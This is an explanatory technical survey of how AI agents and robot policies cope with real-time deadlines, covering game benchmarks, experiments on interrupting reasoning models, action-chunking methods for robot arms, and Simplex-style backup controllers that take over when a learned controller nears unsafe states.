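Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker. Averaged over all speeds, it earned 18% of the available reward in the unseen versions, while their own model earned 83%. The conditions were very different from those in the earlier paper, so this result does not necessarily contradict it. Schneider and colleagues ran AgileThinker on the four-billion-parameter model with 50 to 400 tokens per step. Wen and colleagues ran it on DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which are more than a hundred times larger, with at least 4,000 tokens per step.

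The longest step in the second study was therefore a tenth of the shortest in the first. Wen and colleagues had already found that AgileThinker did badly when its fast model had only 500 tokens to read the advice and respond. It did best with around 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. In the second study even the whole step was shorter than 500 tokens, so the design had little chance to work.

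The winning model had also practised against the clock, while AgileThinker used a model trained only on turn-based versions of the games. We can fairly conclude that such training beats this arrangement of two models when the model is small and the steps are very short. Neither paper reports results for a large model trained against the clock and given thousands of tokens per step. The gradual schedule also requires control over how fast the world moves, which Schneider and colleagues acknowledge is possible in a simulator but not in physical surroundings.

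### How current models do

Both studies used models well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested newer models on 100 small visual games, such as typing a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused while it thought. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5% at normal speed.

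More reasoning barely helped Astra when the game didn't wait. Its pass rate was 8% at its low reasoning setting and 9% at a much higher one, compared with 42% and 57% at the slowest game speed. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses Tetris to explain how an agent might adjust its reasoning. The agent can compare many placements while a piece is high up, but has to decide quickly once the piece nears the stack, because moving the piece also takes time.

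Astra did considerably better, passing 31%, when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write and run code. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key on the screen and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Much as in AgileThinker, the slow model planned and a fast program handled the changes, but the program could handle only the kinds of change the model had prepared it for. As a rough comparison, one of the researchers tried 20 of the games and passed nine.

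### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Adding a new board to unfinished reasoning helps only if the model uses it properly. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* tested this with mathematics and programming problems. The researchers first let a model solve a problem undisturbed. They then cut its recorded reasoning at points between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted a message and let the model continue. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, and the paper also reports results for several other models.

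Some messages were orders to stop and answer at once. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning already done, which is what an agent with an uncertain deadline needs. But after an early stop on a hard problem, the answer was sometimes ten times as long as usual because the models continued reasoning in it, which the paper calls "reasoning leakage". In programming problems, they put this reasoning in code comments. In a game, leakage would use up the time that the order to stop was meant to save.

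Other messages were only requests to hurry. They did little harm on easy problems but lowered accuracy by up to 30% on hard ones. The main cause was "panic", the paper's term for ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining space. GPT-OSS-20B did this in 30.5% of runs on a set of competition problems when the message came 30% of the way through, and in 4.6% when it came at 90%. The 120-billion-parameter version had a higher rate of panic than the 20-billion one, 52.8% against 30.7%.

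In one example, a model was calculating the chance that a lottery player who had won a prize had won the grand prize. It had already counted 115 winning draws, one of which wins the grand prize, so it only had to write down 1/115. After the request to hurry, it wrote 1/105.

For the last kind of interruption, the researchers changed a detail in each problem and sent the correction while the model was reasoning. A problem might first allow scores from 0 upwards, for example, and the message would then say that they start at 1. Accuracy dropped by up to 60% when such corrections came late. About 80% of the errors after corrections at the 30% mark involved "self-doubt", in which the model questioned the correction and often went back to the original version. (The labels describe patterns in the text, and imply nothing about feelings.)

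The problem was smaller when the message included a short statement, written as if it were the model's own thought, that the user had sent the update and that the model had verified this. The loss disappeared on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and shrank on the harder ones. Continuing with the correction also usually took fewer tokens than starting again would have. But all the corrections in the experiment were genuine, and falsely assuring the model that it has checked a message might make it accept a false one just as readily.

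Two differences may explain why these results differ from those of Schneider and colleagues, who found that new observations helped. Their model had been trained on boards that changed while it reasoned, whereas the interrupted models were only told that updates might arrive. A new board also doesn't contradict the old one the way a corrected problem does. The interruption study proposes training on interruptions as a next step, and the Snake results give some reason to expect that this would help.

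The study interrupted the models once per problem, and the models took no actions, so no correction involved work already done. It left out most commercial models because their providers don't let outsiders insert text into the models' reasoning.

### A move cannot be changed once it is made

In all the games that Wen and Schneider and their colleagues used, a move is complete as soon as the game applies it, so the agent can correct a bad move only with its next one. The next move is often enough to recover. A frog that has entered a dangerous lane may have time to leave it, and in Freeway a collision erases only the progress made so far. But in Snake, a single greedy move can decide the game. The scores therefore measure how well an agent chooses its next move from a position that its last move has changed, not whether it could adjust a longer action while carrying it out.

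*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) looks more closely at the time just before an action becomes final. Its agents' tasks included clicking on a moving balloon. The paper compares three ways of handling a click that the model has chosen but the software hasn't yet committed: keeping it, running the model again on a newer screenshot, or updating only the position. Each figure is the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

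| Balloon's movement | Keep the click | Run the model again | Update the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One jump, then still | 0 | 99 | 100 |

At the slower speed, the original click was always close enough to hit the balloon, but running the model again always caused a miss because the new click arrived after the balloon had moved on. Running the model again with better information worked only when the balloon then stayed where it was. Updating the position took about a millisecond, while running the model again added up to 6.1 seconds.

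The researchers had to write the quick update separately for each task, and it can change only a detail such as a position or a typed code. It was not enough in another task, where a trading signal reversed and the right action became the opposite one, so the model had to make a new decision. No update can help if the balloon moves unexpectedly after the software has committed the click but before the application receives it. Chen and Wang suggest predicting the change in that case, but leave this to future work.

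## Robots that rewrite a movement while making it

A move in the games above was over as soon as the game applied it. A robot's reach for a cup may take a second and consist of fifty motor commands, and the controller can replace any command it hasn't yet sent. The hard part is computing the replacement in time and making it fit the movement already under way.

Large robot policies compute too slowly to choose commands one at a time, so they issue them in chunks. Black and colleagues used a policy named π0.5, which takes 76 milliseconds on a fast graphics card to produce fifty commands, enough for one second of movement. Chunks also make the movement more consistent. Policies learn from demonstrations that often contain several good ways of doing the same thing, and a policy that chose each command separately might keep switching between them.

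The simplest way to use chunks is to execute part of one, stop the arm and compute the next. Many earlier systems did this, but the pauses take time and make the arm move in ways that weren't in the policy's training data. In *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a robot arm that paused between chunks often dropped objects. Some robots can't pause at all. If the commands set forces instead of positions, as in the simulated throwing and balancing tasks that Black and colleagues used, there is no command for staying in place. The robot therefore has to continue with the old chunk while the policy computes the next.

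### Chunk length, commands executed and delay

Three numbers determine how such a system behaves:

- H is the chunk length, the number of commands the policy produces in one computation.
- s is the number of commands the robot executes between the start of one computation and the start of the next.
- d is the delay measured in commands. If a computation takes δ milliseconds, including any time on the network, and the robot needs a command every Δt milliseconds, then d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

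At 50 commands a second, Δt is 20 milliseconds. A delay of 100 milliseconds gives d = 5, so the robot executes five commands from the old chunk before the new one is ready.

The numbers have to satisfy

d ≤ s ≤ H − d

The first part holds because the policy can't start a computation until it has finished the previous one. The second part keeps the robot from running out of commands. When a computation starts, the robot has used s commands of its chunk, and it needs d more to keep moving until the next chunk arrives. With H = 50 and d = 5, s can be anything from 5 to 45.

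### How Real-Time Chunking joins two chunks

Two chunks computed from different camera images may follow different routes. In the first section's example, an arm was already on its way over an obstacle when a new chunk contained commands to go under it. Real-Time Chunking, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates the new chunk as a continuation of the old one. It adapts inpainting, a technique for filling in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. The commands that the robot is certain to execute stay fixed, and the method fills in the rest of the new chunk to match them.

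With H = 50, s = 10 and d = 5, the method works as follows:

1. Ten commands after the last computation started, the software takes the latest observation and starts a new computation. Forty commands of the old chunk remain.
2. It estimates the delay from the longest of its recent computations, which here gives five commands.
3. It holds the first five of the forty remaining commands fixed, because the robot will execute them during the computation.
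4. The policy generates fifty commands. The first five match the fixed ones, the next thirty-five follow the old chunk more and more loosely, and the last ten are entirely new.
5. When the new chunk is ready, the robot has already executed the five fixed commands, so it continues with the sixth command of the new chunk.

The method works with policies that use flow matching, which turns random numbers into a chunk in several small steps. An ordinary step is

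A(τ + 1/n) = A(τ) + (1/n) × v

Here A(τ) is the unfinished chunk and n is the number of steps. τ measures progress from pure noise (0) to a finished chunk (1), not elapsed time. The neural network calculates v, the direction in which to change the chunk, from A(τ), τ and the latest observation.

Real-Time Chunking replaces v with

v′ = v + min(β, g) × (Y − Â)ᵀ diag(W) (∂Â/∂A)

where

Â = A + (1 − τ) × v

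g = (1 − τ) / (τ × r²)

r² = (1 − τ)² / (τ² + (1 − τ)²)

Y contains the remaining commands of the old chunk, padded to length H. Â is an estimate of the finished new chunk, so Y − Â is the estimated difference between the old chunk and the new one. W contains a weight for each command, and diag(W) applies each weight to its command. The derivative ∂Â/∂A describes how a small change to the unfinished chunk would change the finished one, and the method uses it to find which change would reduce the difference. Calculating this derivative is the main extra computation, and it raises the time per computation from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

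The factor g sets the strength of the adjustment at each step, and β is the upper limit on g. Without the limit, g would be infinite at the start, when τ = 0. With five steps and β = 5, the limit matters only in the first step, but Black and colleagues found that much higher limits made the movement jerky.

The weights depend on a command's position i in the new chunk, counting from zero:

- Wᵢ = 1 if i < d
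- Wᵢ = cᵢ × (e^cᵢ − 1) / (e − 1) if d ≤ i < H − s, where cᵢ = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1)
- Wᵢ = 0 if i ≥ H − s

In the example, the five fixed commands have a weight of 1. The sixth command, the first the robot will take from the new chunk, has a weight of 0.93. The weight falls to 0.19 by the 23rd command and almost to zero by the 40th. A simpler version gave the fixed commands a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0, but a few fixed commands were sometimes not enough to stop the new chunk from taking a different route.

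### What Real-Time Chunking achieved

Black and colleagues first tested Real-Time Chunking on twelve simulated tasks, with chunks of eight commands and delays of zero to four. They compared it with switching abruptly to each new chunk, with averaging overlapping chunks, and with Bidirectional Decoding, which generates many candidate chunks and picks one that continues the old chunk well. Real-Time Chunking handled delay best, while averaging did badly even without delay.

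They then used two real robot arms for six household and workshop tasks, such as folding shirts and plugging in network cables. The delay was initially about six commands, and they artificially raised it to about 11 and 16. The comparison took 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time. As the delay grew, the robot got steadily slower when it paused between chunks but kept its speed with Real-Time Chunking. At the two longer delays, averaging made the arms oscillate so violently that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

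Real-Time Chunking finished tasks sooner even when the researchers subtracted the time the other robot spent pausing, which suggests it made fewer mistakes. In most tasks the robot could try again after a mistake, so both methods often ended with similar scores. The exception was striking a match and lighting a candle, which allowed no second attempt, and there Real-Time Chunking succeeded clearly more often.

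### Smooth movement and quick reaction

A smooth join between chunks doesn't make the robot notice anything sooner. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, calculate how long a robot takes to react to a sudden event. The policy sees the world only when a computation starts. If an event happens just before that, the robot can respond after one delay. If it happens just after, the event has to wait for the next computation to start and finish. For a robot that keeps moving while it computes, the reaction time is therefore

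between δ and δ + s × Δt

In the example, a computation takes 100 milliseconds and a new one starts every ten commands, or every 200 milliseconds. The delay between an event and the first command that can take it into account ranges from 100 milliseconds, if the event occurs just before a computation starts, to 300 milliseconds, if it occurs just after. For events at random moments, the delay averages 200 milliseconds. The arm then needs more time to change direction.

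If the same robot paused for each computation, its reaction time would range from 100 to 400 milliseconds and average 250. Removing the pauses saves only 50 milliseconds on average, half the time of one computation. Starting computations more often helps more. At the minimum of s = 5, the average reaction time falls to 150 milliseconds and the longest to 200, but the policy then has to compute all the time.

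FASTER shortens the computation itself. An ordinary flow-matching policy refines all the commands in a chunk at the same pace, typically in ten steps, and sends none until all are ready. Lu and colleagues found that the earliest commands settle after only a few steps, presumably because the robot's present position leaves little choice about what comes next. Their method finishes the first command in one step and sends it while the later ones are still in progress. If the refinement counts down from 1 to 0, command i is finished at

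uᵢ = (1 − (i / (H − 1))^α) × u₀

where u₀ is the point reached after the first step (0.9 if there are ten steps), and α, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the other commands follow. At α = 1 they finish at even intervals. A smaller α gives most of them more steps.

The first command needs a tenth of the usual refinement, but the total time saved is smaller because the policy still has to process the camera images. For π0.5 on a fast graphics card, the average reaction time fell from 130 to 112 milliseconds. For X-VLA, which spends more of its time on refinement, it fell from 600 to 229 milliseconds on a slower card. Lu and colleagues calculated these averages from measured computing times and did not time responses to events.

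They also had a robot arm return table-tennis balls after training on about 14 minutes of demonstrations. A robot that paused between chunks failed to respond to the balls. The two other baselines were abrupt switching and a later version of Real-Time Chunking, in which the policy learns during training to continue from fixed commands. Both reacted about equally fast, but this version of Real-Time Chunking swung more smoothly and scored moderately higher than abrupt switching. FASTER began its swing earlier than either and scored best. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter refinement may make the commands slightly less accurate.

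### Adjusting each command before the robot executes it

All these methods still wait for the large policy before they use a new observation. Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Observation Behind*, add a small second network, which they call a correction head, that runs at every command. Their method, A2C2, calculates

command sent = command from the chunk + Δa

The head computes the adjustment Δa from the latest observation, the planned command and that command's position in the chunk. The version for robot manipulation also uses the instruction and some of the large policy's internal results. If a cup slides two centimetres while the arm is reaching for it, the planned command would still move the arm toward the old position, and the head can add the difference immediately.

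Training the head requires no new demonstrations. Sendai and colleagues ran the large policy on the recorded demonstrations and compared its commands with the demonstrator's. The head learned to predict the difference, including for commands late in a chunk, when the policy's observation was already old.

In the twelve simulated tasks that Black and colleagues used, the paper reports that A2C2's success rate was 23 percentage points above Real-Time Chunking's when there was a delay, and 35 above that of abrupt switching. When the delay was short but the robot executed many commands from each chunk, the gains were 7 and 12 points. On LIBERO Spatial, a simulated test of picking up and placing objects, Sendai and colleagues compared A2C2 only with abrupt switching. With a delay of ten commands and 40 commands executed per chunk, A2C2 raised the success rate from 64.4% to 84.2%. With no delay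 and 50 commands per chunk, it raised the rate from 72.2% to 81.6%, so the head also helps when the later commands in a long chunk are outdated.

These experiments took place in simulation and assume that the head always finishes within the time of one command. That is plausible, since the larger of the two heads has 32 million parameters, compared with 450 million for the policy it corrects. But a real robot would also need time to deliver the camera images.

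### Deciding when to abandon a chunk

Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, let a chunk run for as long as it seems to be working. A small network predicts how the camera view should change after each command, using the policy's own numerical summary of the image. The software compares the predicted change with the actual one:

E = 1 − cos(predicted change, actual change)

E is 0 if the two changes point in the same direction, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite. The software raises an alarm when E stays above a threshold for five commands in a row, so a single odd image isn't enough. The threshold is the median of the last 15 values of E plus three times their typical distance from that median.

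After an alarm, the robot discards the rest of the chunk and the policy computes a new one. During this computation only, the software steers the policy towards commands that should bring the view back to what the network had predicted. Without steering, the policy might repeat the movement that had gone wrong.

On MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the π0.5 policy succeeded in 48.7% of trials when it executed all fifty commands of each chunk. Discarding failed chunks raised this to 60.4%, and adding steering raised it to 64.4%. Another table in the paper lists 58.7% for the full method with the same policy, benchmark and baseline score, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On RoboTwin, a different set of 50 simulated tasks, success rose from 65.4% to 73.1%. Computing a new chunk every 30 commands instead of every 50 achieved 69.4% without monitoring, so about half of that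 gain could be had just by computing chunks more often.

Pan and colleagues also compared VLA-Corrector with Real-Time Chunking in 2,500 simulated trials each. Both methods computed new chunks at a similar rate while keeping the robot moving. Real-Time Chunking succeeded in 61.3% of trials and VLA-Corrector in 67.1%. Without steering, VLA-Corrector succeeded in 62.4%, which is too close to Real-Time Chunking's rate to be a clear improvement. Steering in a random direction gave 61.9%. Detecting an error apparently helped little unless the software also used the error to choose a better movement.

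The researchers ran nine tasks on a real robot arm, with 20 trials each. Average success rose from 55.6% to 73.3%. It rose most, from 40% to 68.3%, when a person moved the object or its target while the arm was moving.

The alarm is slower than the other corrections. The arm takes ten commands a second, so five suspicious commands in a row take about 400 milliseconds to accumulate. A steered computation then takes another 243 milliseconds. Monitoring takes 27 milliseconds per command and runs while the arm is moving. By the paper's calculation, Real-Time Chunking could deliver a new chunk within about 300 to 600 milliseconds if it computed one every three commands, but it would need nearly nine times as many computations.

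### Correcting a grip by touch

A camera may not show that a plug is slightly out of line or that a grip is too tight. *TacPAC* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses touch sensors in the robot's fingers. Its policy predicts what the cameras and the fingers will sense and plans a chunk of actions on that basis. The software stores the predicted touch and the plan, and a smaller network compares each new touch image with them to adjust the rest of the chunk. The comparison helps because the same pressure can be right at one stage of a movement and wrong at another.

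Computing the correction also takes time. If the touch image dates from command m and the robot sends d commands during the computation, the software changes only command m + d and later ones. For example, if the image dates from command 12 and the robot sends one command during the computation, it executes command 12 as planned, and command 13 is the first that can change. Each correction starts from the original plan and replaces the previous correction, so a mistaken adjustment doesn't carry over into the next.

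Computing a whole chunk took 628.6 milliseconds, but a correction took 30.4. The correction was ready before the robot moved on to the next command in 98.4% of cases. Ma and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts removed, running 20 trials for each version and task. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Version | Plug | Fruit | Potato chip | Bottle | Expansion card | Average |
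|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 15 | 30 | 60 | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Predicts touch, no correction | 35 | 50 | 65 | 20 | 15 | 37 |
| Corrects by touch, no prediction | 40 | 25 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 33 |
| Has both, but corrects without reading the predicted touch | 40 | 50 | 75 | 40 | 30 | 47 |
| Full system | 80 | 65 | 90 | 40 | 45 | 64 |

The best competing system, T-Rex, averaged 48%. It also corrects chunks by touch, but without a prediction to compare the touch with.

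Correction without prediction did worse than cameras alone on the fruit and the potato chip, the two tasks in which damage counted as failure. Ma and colleagues suggest that touch readings, with no prediction to compare them with, can make the robot depart from a plan that was already right. The difference was one trial out of 20 for the fruit and three for the chip, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the reason for storing the prediction.

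### When the correction contradicts the fixed commands

Suppose the arm in the earlier example is reaching for a cup, and a person's hand comes between them just after a computation has started. The arm executes ten more commands before the next computation begins, and then the five fixed ones. Those fifteen commands take 300 milliseconds, and an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres in that time.

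The first command of the new chunk is also tied to the old plan, with a weight of 0.93. The weights depend only on a command's position, so they stay the same even when the new image shows that the old plan has become wrong. The pull towards the old plan also grows with Y − Â, the disagreement between the old chunk and the new one. The network receives the image of the hand and may overcome this pull, but the method favours continuity most in the first moments after a surprise, when a sharp change may be most necessary.

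Wang and colleagues also point out that the fixed commands come from an older observation, so they may no longer suit the situation in which the robot executes them. Their method, REMAC, trains the policy with this mismatch. It excludes the early part of each chunk from the training objective and gradually replaces the demonstrator's commands with the policy's own, so the policy learns to continue from a start it wouldn't now choose.

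In a difficult grasping task on a real arm, REMAC completed 81% of the steps on average and Real-Time Chunking 75%. When the researchers added delays of 75 and 150 milliseconds, Real-Time Chunking got markedly worse. Black and colleagues had found no such decline with longer added delays. Among other differences, Real-Time Chunking added 55 to 64 milliseconds to each computation in the REMAC study, compared with 21 in the earlier one, and the robot took 15 commands a second instead of 50. Each group was also testing its own method against others. The earlier result shows that Real-Time Chunking can tolerate long delays, but evidently not that it will do so on every robot.

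A2C2 and TacPAC can change a command shortly before the robot executes it, so they lose less time to a contradiction. But both networks learned by minimising squared error, which favours an average of the corrections that fit a situation. An average probably works better for a small shift than for a choice between two opposite ways round an obstacle. VLA-Corrector drops the old plan, but only after its alarm goes off. This would leave the arm without commands until the next chunk arrives, which is acceptable if the arm can hold still but not if it is balancing something.

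The trials in which a person moved the object come closest to a direct test of contradiction. VLA-Corrector still failed in 19 of these 60 trials. Pan and colleagues explain that the disturbance sometimes came when the gripper was already in an awkward position, leaving the robot too little time or space to recover. Steering also can't produce a recovery that the underlying policy never learned.

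### Contact, breakage and what success rates leave out

Contact can make a movement irreversible within a few milliseconds. An arm that closes its fingers too far on a potato chip can open them again, but it can't undo the break. If the force breaks the chip 20 milliseconds after the first touch, even TacPAC's 30-millisecond correction comes too late, so the grip has to be right before contact.

Results from two of TacPAC's competitors give this some support. Dream-Tac predicts touch but can't correct a chunk once it has started, while T-Rex corrects without predicting. T-Rex did better at inserting plugs and cards, where the robot can feel a misalignment and still fix it. Dream-Tac did better with the chip (85% against 75%) and the fruit (40% against 35%). Together, those leads are only three more successes in 40 trials, but they are in the expected direction.

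A high success rate on any of these tests doesn't guarantee safety. A success means the robot finished the task under the test's rules, which often cover little of what happens along the way. In most of the tasks Black and colleagues used, a robot could make a mistake, try again and still earn full marks. That is reasonable if the robot drops a towel, but dropping a knife even once may injure someone. The failure rates also don't distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. An arm that stops short of a plug and one that bends the plug's pins both count as having failed to insert it.

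Pan and colleagues also used only disturbances from which the robot could physically recover, so their results don't cover cases where recovery was impossible. The alarm has a similar limit because its network learned from demonstrations of successful work. It detects unexpected changes in the view, which may be harmless, and it may miss a danger that doesn't alter the view.

The number of trials also limits the conclusions. A robot that succeeded in all 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Many more successful trials would lower that figure, but only for the conditions tested. A guarantee would have to come from something other than the policy's record, such as a trusted second controller that can take over while the robot can still recover.

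## A backup controller that can always take over

Engineers who can't prove that a controller is safe can pair it with a simpler one whose safety they can prove. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, does this with three parts. The main controller normally runs the system, and may be a neural network or anything else too complex to verify. The backup controller performs less well but is proven safe. A switch checks the system at regular intervals and gives control to the backup when necessary.

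Aviation already uses this arrangement. ASTM, a standards organisation, describes the same three parts in its practice F3269-21 for aircraft. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, gives the example of Auto GCAS, which takes over from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA (2024) describe Simplex as an emerging way to allow machine learning in safety-critical systems. The proof covers only the backup and the switch, so in principle it holds however badly the main controller performs.

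### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. It is usually smaller than the set of safe states. A car doing 15 metres a second, ten metres from a wall, hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer brake in time. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) calls a monitor that trips in such a state "late by construction".

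Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, give a precise switching condition. At each check, the switch reads the system's state and the main controller's current command. It then calculates every state the system could reach before the next check, Δt later. The main controller stays in charge only if

- no state the system could pass through in that time is unsafe, and
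- every state it could be in at the next check is recoverable.

The backup can always take over because the system starts in a recoverable state and, at each check, either the next state is certain to be recoverable too or the backup takes over immediately, while the current state is still recoverable. This proof assumes that the calculation finishes within Δt and that the hardware works, since Simplex isn't meant to handle hardware failures.

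The switch has to act this early because the effects of a command continue after the command ends. An artificial pancreas gives insulin to people with diabetes but cannot counteract an excessive dose. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2020), Phan, Grosu and colleagues therefore use a backup that only turns the pump off. The patient's blood sugar may still be normal when the pump delivers too much, so the switch has to predict the fall and block the dose.

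Robots can also become unable to recover before anything looks wrong. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 66 failed runs of a robot policy in simulation, testing whether each run could still succeed from each saved point between action chunks. Only 14 of the runs contained a point from which letting the policy continue met the paper's criterion for recovery. Where the robot later dropped the object, the last such point came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so a monitor triggered by the drop would have been too late.

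With a scripted recovery movement instead, 33 of the same 66 runs contained a recoverable point. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on the backup. *RISK* (2026), which looks for weaknesses in industrial control systems, defines "too late to recover" as when the recovery procedure actually installed can no longer succeed. An emergency shutdown doesn't count as success.

The backup also needs enough power over the system. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* requires the backup to be able to act more strongly than the controller it replaces, because otherwise it can't undo what that controller did. Suppose a quantity grows by 10% at every step, its safe limit is 100, and the backup can remove at most 5 per step. At 40 the quantity grows by 4, so the backup can bring it down, but at 60 it grows by 6 and the backup can only slow the rise. The backup therefore has to take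 over by the time the quantity reaches 50, where the growth per step equals the most it can remove.

### Stopping distance

The simplest backup for a car is to brake as hard as possible. Braking at a constant rate a from speed v takes v/a seconds. The average speed during that time is v/2, so the car travels

(v/2) × (v/a) = v²/(2a)

If t seconds pass before the brakes act, the car first travels v × t at its original speed. It can avoid an obstacle at distance d only if

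v × t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 18.75 metres. Braking half a second late adds 7.5 metres, for a total of 26.25. If an obstacle is 25 metres away, the car hits it at about 3.9 metres per second, whereas braking immediately would have stopped it more than six metres short.

The car must start braking by the time it is 18.75 metres from the obstacle. From 25 metres, it reaches that point in about 0.42 seconds. That time has to cover waiting for the switch's next check, noticing the obstacle, deciding to brake and activating the brakes.

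The formula also assumes that the car keeps a steady speed during the delay. If the main controller could accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared in that half-second, the car would need 30.6 metres to stop instead of 26.25. The switch therefore has to account for every state the car could reach under the main controller, not only the one it seems to be heading for.

For more complicated systems, Yang and colleagues find recoverable states with a barrier certificate. This is a function B that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in the starting states, and never increases while the backup is in control. A system that starts with B at or below zero can therefore never become unsafe under the backup. For the braking car,

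B = v²/(2a) − d

works. As the car brakes, both terms shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. If it is zero or negative when braking begins, the car stops in time.

Phan and colleagues applied the stopping rule to a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres a second, which needs 0.2 metres to stop. They added 0.2 metres of clearance and one centimetre for anything that might stick out between its sensors' lines of sight. At full speed, the rover's state is recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. The rover can travel another eight centimetres before the next check, so if it is heading straight for an obstacle, the switch has to act when the obstacle is about 0.49 metres away.

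### A checked plan in reserve

Proving a backup safe in advance is difficult when the system is complex. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the backup's plans while the system runs. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under software control.) Each step works as follows:

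1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a sequence that starts with this command and then makes the system safe. For a car, the sequence might be to drive on for a tenth of a second and then brake to a stop.
3. The switch checks the whole sequence by simulation or, where there is uncertainty, by calculating all the states the system might reach. If the sequence is safe, the switch stores it in place of the old one.
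4. The system executes the first command of the stored sequence, and the rest stays in store. If only one command is left, such as "remain stopped", the system repeats it.

If the new sequence is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the system continues with the old sequence. In the car example, the next stored command is to brake. If the following check succeeds a tenth of a second later, the main controller regains control and the car has slowed by only 0.6 metres a second. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) had already described a stored recovery sequence, but in that design the backup stayed in control permanently after a fault.

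The safety proof requires that the system start with a safe sequence and that the switch accept only sequences that stay safe forever under any disturbance the model allows. The switch then either keeps a safe sequence or replaces it with another, so the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose. Safety therefore depends on the check, which needs an accurate model of the system and realistic limits on the disturbances. The stored commands must also reach the machine even if one of the controllers crashes, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest separate hardware as extra protection.

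This proof would also hold for a switch that rejected every new sequence. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the main controller always keeps control. The main controller's commands must all be recoverable, the backup must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the switch must accept every safe sequence. Real controllers are unlikely to meet these conditions perfectly.

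Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. In one test, twelve robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The switch fell back on stored commands ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7. In a version with seven robots, calculating the effects of sensor errors or disturbances took at most about two milliseconds.

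The other tests used simulated F-16 aircraft on collision courses. The backup was a set of neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft, which the researchers adapted to larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

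The fifteen-aircraft check is less certain to run in real time. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, and the controllers made a new decision every two seconds. A processor handling the fifteen aircraft one after another could simulate only about the next seven seconds of flight between decisions, but a quarter turn at the strongest commanded rate takes 30 seconds. Several processors in parallel might solve this. If they didn't, the stored plan would still keep the aircraft safe, but they would start by flying in circles.

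Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022), in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, ran their checks on real aircraft. An unsafe controller was sending two small drones toward the same place, and the system kept them apart. It updated its commands 100 times a second, adjusting them just enough to keep a safe region within the backup's reach. In this design the backup may never have to fly the drone, but it must still be proven safe beforehand, as in the original Simplex.

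### Taking over too early

A switch can keep a system safe and still hand control to the backup far too often. Calculations of the recoverable region usually leave out some recoverable states, and Yang and colleagues note that this causes unnecessary handovers. In a test with four aircraft, the original collision-avoidance system kept them at least 5,342 feet apart when 1,500 was enough. Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart, with much smaller detours.

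A takeover disrupts the agent's task more if the backup can't give control back. In early Simplex designs, the main controller stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues instead return control to the rover's neural network once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. This is well beyond the distance at which the backup takes over, and the gap prevents constant switching. They also retrain the network while the backup is driving. In 1,000 test runs, retraining reduced the number in which the network would have triggered a takeover from 100 to 8, and increased the number that reached the target from 865 to 970.

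An early takeover can prevent an adaptive controller from recovering from a fault. Suppose an actuator on a spacecraft starts pushing in the opposite direction to its commands. The controller detects the reversal only from the spacecraft's response, so its first correction makes the error worse. The spacecraft may cross a safety limit before the controller has learned to reverse its commands. If the switch trips at the first breach and stays with the backup, the controller can't finish adapting and regain control.

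*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) reports this problem in a simulated spacecraft. A learned controller that inferred actuator faults in flight recovered from 97.8% of reversed actuators and 94.4% of faults that changed an actuator's strength, within the range of faults used in its training. A conventional controller that didn't account for faults recovered from none. But a shield that switched to a safe hold and stayed there could suppress the learned controller. Switching to a backup may also not help when an actuator is reversed, because a backup that doesn't know about the reversal will push the wrong way.

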